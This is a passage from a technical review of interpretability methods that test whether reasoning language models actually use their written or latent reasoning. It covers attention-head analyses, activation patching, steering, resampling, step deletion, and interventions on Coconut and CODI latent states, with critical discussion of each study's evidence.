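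Zhang and colleagues use the term "reasoning-focus heads" for the heads that attend most from the answer to the reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the top ten are in layers 8 to 16. They overlap little with two known types: induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long context.

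On an attention map, these heads trace a diagonal track as they move along the reasoning. Many tracks stop near a "wait" or "alternatively", where the model begins to check its work or try another method. Some maps have several parallel tracks, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the model recognising several solutions and trying to include them all.

Restating the reasoning would produce much the same attention pattern. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes heads in Qwen3-8B whose attention forms a diagonal whenever the model copies a span of text. If an answer repeats a solution line by line, its attention should move through the solution in the same order, and a solution that appears twice in the reasoning could produce two tracks. The tracks are good evidence that a model draws on its reasoning while writing it up, but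 they don't establish where the final number comes from.

### Changing the conclusion

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model causally uses its written reasoning. They used pairs of simple questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The model wrote reasoning for each question, and the researchers edited the endings so the two texts had the same length and format. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the residual stream from the pentagon run into the hexagon run at the token that states the conclusion.

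They measured the result with logits, the scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities. If $d$ is the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6", the usual normalised effect is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{hexagon}}}{d_{\text{pentagon}}-d_{\text{hexagon}}}$$

This is 0 if patching does nothing and 1 if it makes the model favour "5" as strongly as in the pentagon run.

In their main example, the effect reached about 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues call highly effective in flipping the answer. However, if the two original runs favour their answers equally strongly, an effect of 0.5 only ties "5" with "6". That is still a large effect for one token, because the rest of the reasoning was about a hexagon.

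The effect of patching the conclusion faded in the middle layers, around where patching the last tokens before the answer began to work. The information therefore seems to move to the answer in these layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. This supports the attention finding, but the researchers did not block those heads, so other heads in the same layers could be responsible.

The patched token also states the answer, so the experiment shows that the model reads a conclusion from its reasoning, but not whether the steps before the conclusion mattered. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gives a reason to distinguish use of the conclusion from use of the steps. It found that performance depended mainly on whether the prompt included the final answer, and that models were poor at deducing the answer from the reasoning alone.

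### Reading order in correct and incorrect solutions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, investigated whether the diagonal track is related to correctness. They studied two distilled R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, mainly on GSM8K, and summarised where each answer token attends with a centroid:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{j}{T}\,\tilde a_{i,j}$$

Here $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\tilde a_{i,j}$ is the attention from answer token $i$ to reasoning token $j$, rescaled so that the weights on the reasoning sum to 1. A centroid near 0 means that attention is concentrated at the start of the reasoning, and a centroid near 1 means that it is concentrated at the end. The centroid can also fall at a position that receives no attention. For example, an answer token that puts 75% of its weight at 0.2 and 25% at 0.8 has a centroid of 0.35.

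In correct solutions, the centroid usually moved forward as the model wrote its answer, while attention kept returning to key steps such as constraints, plans and conclusions. Chen and colleagues call this combination "benign self-reading". Three people judged whether it was present in solutions from the 8-billion-parameter R1 model:

| Solutions | Pattern, correct | Pattern, incorrect | No pattern, correct | No pattern, incorrect | Judges disagreed |
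|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | 159 | 3 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 correct and 50 incorrect | 48 | 4 | 2 | 46 | 0 |

In the random sample, 98% of solutions with the pattern were correct, compared with 34% of those without it. The association is strong, but people judging attention maps by eye may be biased if they know which answers are right.

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of internal certainty. A simpler explanation is that difficult problems lead to both long, messy reasoning and more mistakes. An answer can't easily follow reasoning in order if the reasoning keeps changing direction. On MATH-500, the pattern was less regular even in correct solutions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to longer reasoning with more detours. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions of similar length would help separate the two explanations.

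In one unusual case, the reasoning reached the right result but the answer was wrong. Grady gives Gage 8 red and 5 blue cubes, and the problem says that Gage "had" 10 red and 12 blue. The reasoning switched repeatedly between a total of 22, if those numbers already include the gift, and 35, if they don't. It settled on 35, but the answer was 22. Attention from the answer was spread widely over the reasoning and didn't move forward through it. The answer didn't follow the final conclusion, but it may still have depended on the earlier passages supporting 22.

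### Steering the model towards orderly reading

Chen and colleagues tested whether better reading improves answers by using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it writes. The usual vector is the average activation in correct solutions minus the average in incorrect ones. They scored each solution on how closely its attention matched the benign pattern, then built the vector from the 80% of correct solutions with the highest scores and the 80% of incorrect ones with the lowest. They also used separate vectors for the reasoning and the answer.

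On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model solved 85.8% of problems without steering, 86.7% with the usual vector and 88.1% with the new ones. Accuracy also rose for the other models and datasets, including SVAMP, where the researchers reused the GSM8K vectors.

This supports the attention finding less strongly than it may seem. The vectors still contrast correct solutions with incorrect ones, so they can carry any difference between the two, and steering changes activations without directly setting where the answer attends. The most informative test steered the model only while it wrote its answer, when the reasoning was already fixed. Accuracy rose 0.8 points to 86.6%, a gain of about 11 of the 1,319 test problems. Because the answers were randomly sampled, a difference this small could be chance. Most of the 2.3-point gain therefore seems to require steering the reasoning as well, which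 suggests the model improved mainly by reasoning better.

### How Bogdan and colleagues find receiver heads

*Thought Anchors* measures how much each sentence in a model's reasoning influences later ones. Bogdan and colleagues mainly used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten MATH problems that it solved 25–75% of the time and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each.

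To find receiver heads, they score each sentence by the average attention it receives from later sentences in a given head, excluding nearby ones. They then calculate the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when a few scores are far above the rest.

A head with high kurtosis concentrates its attention on the same few sentences from any later position in the text. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tend to attend to the same sentences as each other, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. But randomly selected heads also correlate at 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to these 16 heads.

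A sentence's position could explain part of the result. Later sentences share attention with more text, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may not cancel out and that leaving out nearby sentences only partly corrects for them. In exploratory checks, they found no sign that position invalidated the results.

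### Attention compared with resampling

To measure a sentence's effect on the final answer, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue from just before it 100 times, and from just after it another 100 times. They kept only those continuations from before the sentence that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of sentence $S$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid \text{different sentence})\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big]$$

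where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0 if both sets of continuations give the same distribution of answers, and grows as they differ.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count. It then suggests calculating the value in decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identifies this suggestion as the most important sentence in the solution. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal its importance, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

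The two methods also rank types of sentence differently. Calculations have the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt have larger effects under resampling. Attention from receiver heads partly matches the resampling results:

| Type of sentence | Attention from receiver heads | Effect on the answer under resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Making a plan | High | High |
| Expressing doubt or changing course | High | High |
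| Checking earlier work | High | Low |
| Calculating | Low | Low |

Sentences that check earlier work are the exception. They usually come late, when the answer may already be settled, so a model can attend to them strongly even if they are unlikely to change the answer.

For individual sentences, the agreement is weaker. The third method compared here is attention suppression, which blocks attention to one sentence in every layer and head. The average rank correlations between the three methods, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

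| Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.30) |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) |
| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27) |

The first two rows compare each sentence's average effect on later sentences, while the third compares effects on individual later sentences. Attention agrees with each causal method about as well as the causal methods agree with each other. Attention could therefore be a reasonable substitute that needs less compute, as Bogdan and colleagues suggest, but a correlation of 0.22 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. It would be unsafe to conclude from attention alone that a particular sentence mattered.

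The causal methods may agree poorly for several reasons. Resampling results include indirect effects and random noise, while suppression is meant to measure direct effects and puts the model in unfamiliar conditions.

### Disabling the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the heads matter by disabling those with the highest kurtosis and comparing the result with disabling the same number of other heads in each layer. The model attempted each of 32 problems 16 times. Its accuracy with all 1,920 heads active was 64.1%.

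| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Disabling 512 receiver heads did significantly more damage than disabling 512 other heads ($p=0.02$), but 512 is over a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others. This doesn't establish that the sentences they attend to are important, because disabling a head also removes anything else it does.

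In an experiment described in a forum post, a researcher disabled 20 receiver heads in two R1 models and recalculated the importance of sentences on a single problem, using 12 rollouts. One problem is too few to draw a conclusion, but planning sentences became more important and calculations less so. If plans influenced the answer mainly through receiver heads, disabling those heads should have made plans less important. Disabling random heads reduced the importance of every type of sentence except statements of the final answer, and disabling receiver heads in a third model, Qwen3 14B, had no significant effect.

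### Necessary steps that resampling misses

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a simpler resampling measure on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The importance of a step is the chance of reaching the original answer when resampling from just after the step, minus the chance when resampling from just before it. In one solution, two sentences with similar wording both suggest that the model may have made an error. The first is a general remark about the problem setup and does not change the chance of reaching the original answer. The second questions the coordinates of one point and raises that chance from 52% to 94%, so its importance is 0.42.

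Few steps have an effect above the paper's threshold of 0.1. The paper also reports that turning on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's thinking mode raised the share of solutions likely to be correct from the first step onwards. The share rose from 24% to 61%, which the paper interprets as more problems being effectively solved before the response begins.

That doesn't follow, because the model still writes its reasoning in every continuation. A high chance of success at the start may only mean that the model reliably finds the steps it needs. In the grass problem, nearly every continuation might include "12/4=3", so resampling that step would give it an importance near 0, even though changing the 3 to a 5 could change the answer to 500. Resampling tests whether writing this step instead of another mattered, while editing tests whether the answer depends on what the step contains. Bogdan and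 colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only resampled steps with a different meaning, but few samples remain when the model almost always writes the same thing.

### Removing steps

Deleting steps avoids the problem of predictable sentences. Nikankin and colleagues did this with five reasoning models on two sets of maths problems. They first removed steps that gave away the answer and cut the reasoning off once it was sufficient. They then kept deleting steps as long as the model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text stayed fairly probable under the model.

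Choosing steps by their gradients left 18–31% of the shortened reasoning, averaged over problems. Deleting steps in random order left 22–33%, and using another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose them left 31–43%. Gemini's choices, which were based on the text, therefore did worse than random order. The gradient method usually left the least, but random order left slightly less for one model on one dataset.

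A small set of steps can therefore be enough. But as with the redundant sentences in Serrano and Smith's tests, this doesn't mean the model ignored the others.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each reasoning step on every later step and on the answer. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or other unit at a time and records how much less probable each later unit becomes. A linear model turns these changes into scores. The method takes much less compute than resampling because it doesn't need to generate new text.

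They also tried a cheaper version that sets the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer, then estimates the effect on the output with a small network. To compare methods, they deleted the steps that each one ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier units, and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. Higher scores are better. These are the results on GSM8K, using the best version of each method for each model except AttriCoT, which is the standard version:

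| Method | R1 Llama 8B | R1 Qwen 14B | R1 Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking sentences, as in *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model to rank steps | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Zeroing attention in one layer | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The comparison favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it both calculates and tests its scores by deleting steps. This advantage doesn't explain why zeroing attention in one layer did so much worse than masking a sentence throughout the model. Wei and colleagues point out that their attention method ignores how removing a step changes the keys and values of the steps after it. If "12/4=3" has already influenced the next line, the model can still get the result from that line after one layer stops attending to the original step.

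## What do interventions on latent states show, and where do they mislead?

Researchers test whether answers depend on latent states by removing the states, corrupting them or replacing them with states from another problem. Across these tests, Coconut and CODI can solve ProsQA without their latent states and rely on them more for arithmetic. The results differ on how much the arithmetic depends on the states' content, because most of the tests also change something other than that content.

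### What each test can establish

Suppose a model has correctly answered 300 to the grass problem. What a test supports depends on whether the answer then changes.

| Test | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the latent states | The model needs something at those positions, but perhaps not their content | The model can answer without them, but may use them when they are present |
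| Add noise to them | The answer is sensitive to the states, or the noise disrupted the whole model | The answer doesn't need the details that the noise destroyed |
| Insert another problem's states | The answer depends on their content, especially if it becomes the other problem's answer | Content specific to this problem makes little difference |
| Block attention to them (attention knockout) | The blocked position needs direct access to them | Their content may still arrive through other positions |
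| Patch correct states into a run on the wrong problem | If the right answer returns, the states carry enough information to restore it | Other positions may overrule them |

An intervention on latent states is most informative when it changes the model's answer to one predicted in advance. Suppose researchers take latent states from the problem about Janet's ducks, whose answer is 18, and insert them while the model works on a problem it would otherwise answer with 300. If the model now answers 18, the inserted states carried that answer or enough information to work it out. A change to an unrelated number, such as 47, may only mean that the intervention disrupted the model's computation.

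### Removing every latent state

Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI on ProsQA and GSM8K, along with two controls. The fixed-token control has Coconut's format and staged training, but its extra positions receive the same learned tokens for every problem, so the model never feeds a hidden vector back. The mixed-stage control keeps the feedback but takes 30% of its training steps from stages other than the current one.

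They then removed the latent states, or the fixed tokens, at test time.

| Base model | Method | ProsQA | ProsQA, removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 | Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2 | Mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama | Coconut | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
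| Llama | CODI | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama | Fixed tokens | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama | Mixed stages | 99.8% | 99.8% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

On ProsQA, only the mixed-stage control with GPT-2 lost accuracy. On GSM8K, Coconut lost 28 points with GPT-2 and 21 with Llama. The two controls give reasons to doubt that these losses mean most of the arithmetic happens in Coconut's latent states.

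### Losing computing steps along with content

Removing the fixed tokens from the Llama control lowered its score by 23 points, even though those tokens contain no information about the problem. Their positions are still useful because at each one, the model's layers can attend to the question, process it and store results that later positions can use. Removing a latent state takes away this extra computation as well as whatever the state contained.

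Removing the latent states also puts the model in a situation its later training never covered. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, models trained to answer GSM8K problems directly score 16.8% with GPT-2 and 30.1% with Llama. Coconut without its latent states scores 7.7% and 12.1%. Since this is worse than models that never had latent states, part of Coconut's loss must come from the unfamiliar format.

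The fixed-token control gives a better estimate of what feeding hidden vectors back contributes, because both models keep all their positions. Coconut beats the control on GSM8K by 9.3 points with GPT-2 and 6.4 with Llama. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so some of the gap could be variation between training runs.

The mixed-stage control with GPT-2, by contrast, improves from 30.8% to 39.1% when its latent states are removed. This is probably because the earliest training stage trains the model to write out every step, so without latent states it may go back to written reasoning. Its accuracy is then close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues report for written reasoning with GPT-2. The Llama version reaches 49.4%, against 53.3% for written reasoning. Anyone who removes latent states should therefore check whether the model starts writing steps instead.

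### One model that can answer in three ways

Comparing the same model with and without latent reasoning also controls for training. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* describes models trained to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. A control token selects the mode. Because these models were trained to answer directly, running them without latent reasoning doesn't put them in an unfamiliar situation.

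| Base model | Latent method | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, latent | GSM8K, written | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama | Coconut | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama | CODI | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

The two modes are almost equal on ProsQA, which fits the earlier evidence from Hao and colleagues that most of Coconut's gain there comes from its training.

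On GSM8K, latent reasoning adds at most 5.9 points of accuracy and sometimes lowers it. The losses in the removal test are far larger, but results from the three-way models may understate what latent states can do. Coconut with GPT-2 reaches 33.1% when trained only for latent reasoning and 22.1% when training is shared with the other modes. Learning to answer directly may reduce how much a model learns to use its latent states. The contribution of latent reasoning to Coconut's arithmetic therefore probably lies between the small gain on GSM8K and the losses in the removal test.

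### Stopping early

The same researchers also ended latent reasoning after zero to five states instead of the usual six. They recorded the point after which the answer no longer changed, as a share of the full reasoning:

| Base model | Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8K | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama | GSM8K | 91% | 23% | 38% |
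| Llama | ProsQA | 75% | 0% | 1% |

These averages compare each answer with the model's own final answer, so a wrong answer that never changes also counts as settled. An answer could settle early because the model has solved the problem or because more latent states wouldn't help.

The ProsQA result bears on Hao and colleagues' suggestion that Coconut's latent states explore several chains of rules in parallel and gradually narrow them down. The workshop version of *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* concludes that Coconut doesn't need such a search to achieve high accuracy, but accepts that the model might still search when the latent states are present.

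Aswal and colleagues tested the evidence that Coconut performs a search by measuring how evenly it spread its probability over the candidate categories at each depth, on a scale where 1 means equal probabilities. The value fell from 0.47 after one latent state to 0.14 after four, as expected if a search were narrowing. But it fell similarly, from 0.51 to 0.13, in the fixed-token control, which has no feedback from one state to the next. In the mixed-stage control, which does have feedback, the correct candidate ranked first 91% of the time after one state but 71% after four. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on feedback.

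Researchers disagree similarly about arithmetic. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that a complete reference solution could be decoded from the latent states and the numbers in the question for 65–93% of correctly solved problems. Solutions taken from other problems appeared in only 2–8%, even with five attempts. It concludes that the models probably calculate step by step. The comparison rules out the possibility that the decoder would find any solution it looked for, but Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results from the fixed-token control too.

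They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a full solution that passed three such checks per step in 67% of correctly solved problems. This shows that the states depend closely on the question, but testing whether the answer depends on the states requires changing the states directly.

### Backups that hide a state's effect

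In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one latent state at a time with zeros, let the model recompute the later states, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the rate reached around 10–20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%.

The effect was often largest for a state in the middle of the sequence. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and answers changed less often with larger base models. The count includes wrong answers that became right, so a rate of 15% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 15 points.

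If intervening on one latent state has little effect, the model may still use that state, because latent states can be redundant, as in Liang and Pan's small CODI model. Other components can also compensate for one that a researcher has disabled, an effect called self-repair. Aswal and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues on this effect and argue that a model may use its latent states even if it can replace them with another circuit.

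Their fixed-token control may be an example of a backup. Its accuracy on ProsQA doesn't change when they remove the extra positions, but it falls when they keep the positions and remove the problem-specific part of the vectors there. The model may read these vectors when they are present and use the question alone when they aren't. The altered vectors might also have disrupted the model, so this result doesn't prove that it has a backup.

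Researchers can test for redundancy by removing states in groups as well as one at a time. To look for self-repair, they can disable a state and its suspected backup together, then compare the damage with the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. If each can replace the other, disabling both should do much more damage than that sum. Inserting wrong content into the state can also help, because the state still competes with the backup.

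Li and colleagues also measured how changing one latent state affected the answer the model would give from each later state. In written reasoning, changing a step mostly affected the next one, but in latent reasoning the effect often skipped to a much later state. A researcher who checks only the next state could therefore miss most of the effect.

They also stopped the reasoning after different numbers of latent states, and counted a problem as solved once any of these stops had produced the correct answer. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved often kept rising up to the sixth state. This share cannot fall even if later states turn a right answer into a wrong one, so it exaggerates how much the extra states help.

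### Inputs unlike anything in training

If an answer changes after researchers insert zeros, or noise as large as Cui and colleagues used, the change may show only that the model can't handle strange inputs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For CODI with Llama, they compared replacing latent states with zeros to five other replacements, including the average of all latent states, the average for that step, and the original state with added noise. The pattern across steps was similar, but noisier replacements usually changed fewer answers. Their results are therefore more reliable about which states matter most than about how much each one matters.

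An average state is a more realistic replacement than zeros. Aswal and colleagues split each latent state into a part typical of its step, a part typical of the problem, and a remainder. When they kept only the part typical of the step, every problem received the same six vectors. With GPT-2 on GSM8K, this lowered accuracy more than any of their other tests of this kind. Removing that part did the least damage, and random noise of about the same size did hardly any.

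This is some of the best evidence that arithmetic answers depend on the content of latent states, because the model kept all its computing steps and received vectors of a normal kind. The test is imperfect because an average of many states may not resemble any real one. The noise may also have changed the states less than removing everything specific to the problem. On ProsQA, the same replacements made little difference to Coconut or CODI with either base model.

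States from an unrelated problem are even more realistic, as in the tests by Viveiros and colleagues with unrelated images. The other problem should have the same format and a similar number of steps, because the model might otherwise react to differences in either. Checking whether the model still answers in the right format also helps.

### Answers that stay right for another reason

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports a swap test on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the researchers swapped latent states between questions, then did the same with written reasoning.

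| Reasoning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Written | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |

They conclude that Coconut's latent states have very little influence on its answers. Accuracy alone would support this, but more than one in six answers changed, so corrections and new mistakes must have cancelled out. Some answers might have changed anyway if the model sampled them at random, so the test needs a baseline in which the model answers each question twice with that question's own states.

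The model's training also limits what this result shows. The researchers had taught it latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems, so it had never learned to use latent states for exam questions. It may have answered them from knowledge it already had. The same would happen with any question the model can answer without reasoning, no matter how much it depends on latent states for other questions. A better test would use only problems the model fails without reasoning, as Nikankin and colleagues did for written steps.

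A second experiment shifted the reasoning towards a cheerful tone and had GPT-4o judge whether the output was cheerful. The Llama 3 model's success rate rose from 26% to 100% with written reasoning, but only from 3% to 3.75% with Coconut. Three other models showed a similar contrast, though it was smaller in one, and a test of safety behaviour gave a similar result. But tone passes easily from written steps to an answer, and changing it reveals little about whether an answer depends on a calculated result. Coconut training had also damaged the Llama 3 model's writing, raising the perplexity of its text from 11 to 238.

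The paper also tests whether Coconut learns shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers changed the MMLU training questions so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C, then tested the model on a balanced set. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training.

The second experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining facts from several passages. The researchers added a passage about the correct answer to each training question, without saying that it was the answer. The trained model's accuracy was nearly 100% when the test questions had similar passages, 13% when they had none, and almost 0% when the passages were about a wrong answer. A model trained without the added passages stayed slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

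These experiments show that Coconut can learn shortcuts, but they include no matching results for written reasoning, so they don't establish that latent reasoning is more prone to shortcuts. They also don't test whether the shortcut passes through the latent states. A latent state could carry the hint that C is usually right, and the answer would then depend on that state for a bad reason.

Researchers can guard against accidental agreement by swapping states only between problems with different answers. They should then measure accuracy, how often the answer changes, and how often the new answer is the other problem's answer.

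### Correct latent states with the wrong question

Aswal and colleagues followed the first part of this advice when they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They paired each original problem with another that had a different answer and ran the model on both. They then copied vectors from the run on the original problem into the run on the other problem, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the predictions for the original.

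They measured the difference between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The recovery is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{partner}}}$$

where $D_{\text{partner}}$ is the divergence from the original predictions without patching and $D_{\text{patched}}$ is the divergence after it. Full recovery is 1, no effect is 0, and a negative value means that patching made things worse. The average divergences for GPT-2 give these values:

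| Model and task | Patch the whole question | Patch all latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Coconut, GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| CODI, GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Fixed tokens, GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.43 |

On arithmetic, Coconut's latent states can partly override a question that points to a different answer, but on ProsQA they have almost no such effect. This result agrees with the removal test. Unlike removal, this intervention keeps every position, so the model doesn't lose computing steps.

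However, the fixed-token control recovers nearly as much as CODI. Its inputs are the same for every problem, but its layers can still gather information from the question at those positions. Patching therefore shows that the positions hold information about the problem, but not whether that information is a calculated result or a copy of the numbers in the question. Researchers could test this with pairs of problems that have different numbers but the same intermediate result. Swapping the states between the two problems should leave the answer unchanged if the states hold only that result, but might change it if they hold copies of the numbers.

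The results for Llama are another reason for caution about low recovery. Patching all of Coconut's latent states on GSM8K gave a recovery of about 0.20. Patching the marker where the answer begins gave 0.73, mostly because of the later layers, where the vector already contains much of the model's prediction. Information could have passed from the latent states to the marker before the patch, leaving the wrong content there. Attention knockout can miss a state's effect in the same way unless researchers block attention to that state from every later position, not just the answer position.

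### Why Aswal and colleagues call use graded

A model that does equally well without its latent states may be insensitive to them, or their normal effect may be too small to change an answer. Aswal and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by changing a latent state only along the directions to which the answer is most sensitive.

They calculated the gradient of the loss at the answer with respect to each latent state, over many problems. They then found the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of the gradients' energy (their total squared length). For Coconut with GPT-2, this took about 12 of the 768 dimensions on ProsQA and 127 on GSM8K. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, the intervention is

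$$h\leftarrow h+(\alpha-1)BB^{\top}h$$

The term $BB^{\top}h$ is the part of the state that lies in the sensitive directions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes this part, setting it to 1 leaves the state unchanged, and higher values amplify it. The control applies the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

Removing the sensitive part lowered Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing a random part left it at 34.6%. The size of the change doesn't explain this difference, because the sensitive part has about 37% of the state's length and a random part with as many dimensions would have about 41%. For CODI, accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.7%, while removing random directions left it at 41.6%. Nothing changed for Coconut on ProsQA.

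Amplification gave a more complicated result. The table shows the share of answers that changed with GPT-2:

| Amplification | Coconut, ProsQA, sensitive | Coconut, ProsQA, random | Coconut, GSM8K, sensitive | Coconut, GSM8K, random | CODI, GSM8K, sensitive | CODI, GSM8K, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| 10 times | 0.2% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 37.5% | 58.2% |
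| 50 times | 17.2% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 39.9% | 94.0% |
| 100 times | 34.4% | 1.2% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 40.0% | 94.4% |

On ProsQA, Coconut's latent states can change its answers if the right directions in them become strong enough. Aswal and colleagues therefore think that latent states influence a model to varying degrees, rather than being either used or bypassed. They think the effect on ProsQA is too weak to show up when they remove the states.

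A degree of use is a better description than a yes or no, but these results show more about what the states could do than about what they normally do. Amplifying the sensitive part tenfold changed only one ProsQA answer in 500. The fixed-token control was even more sensitive, with 49.4% of answers changing at 100-fold amplification, so sensitivity doesn't depend on feeding reasoning back. CODI's ProsQA answers hardly changed at any amplification. Under normal conditions, Coconut still seems to make almost no use of its latent states on ProsQA.

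In the arithmetic columns, amplifying random directions by 10 times or more changed at least as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones, so strong amplification seems to disrupt the model whatever the direction. The results at 2 times are more informative, especially for CODI. Aswal and colleagues suspect the same kind of disruption in the fixed-token control with Llama, whose ProsQA answers hardly changed until a sudden jump at 100 times.

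### Attention in the same models

Aswal and colleagues also measured attention in these models, so we can compare it directly with the effects of removal. They took the attention weights from the marker where the answer begins, averaged them over all layers and heads, and summed those on the latent states.

For Coconut and CODI with GPT-2, the attention patterns are consistent with the results of removing latent states. Both models largely ignore their latent states on ProsQA but give them considerable attention on GSM8K, where removing them lowers accuracy.

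In other cases, attention does not match the effect of removing the attended positions. With GPT-2, the fixed-token control attends to its extra positions on ProsQA, although removing them makes no difference. Even base models with no training in latent reasoning attend significantly to such positions when the researchers insert them. With Llama, Coconut and CODI attend only slightly more to their latent states on GSM8K than on ProsQA, but removing the states lowers both models' scores by about 21 points on GSM8K and does not lower them on ProsQA.

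Removing the latent states exaggerates how much their content matters, and averaging attention over all heads can hide a head that attends strongly to them. Neither problem explains why the control attends to positions it doesn't need.
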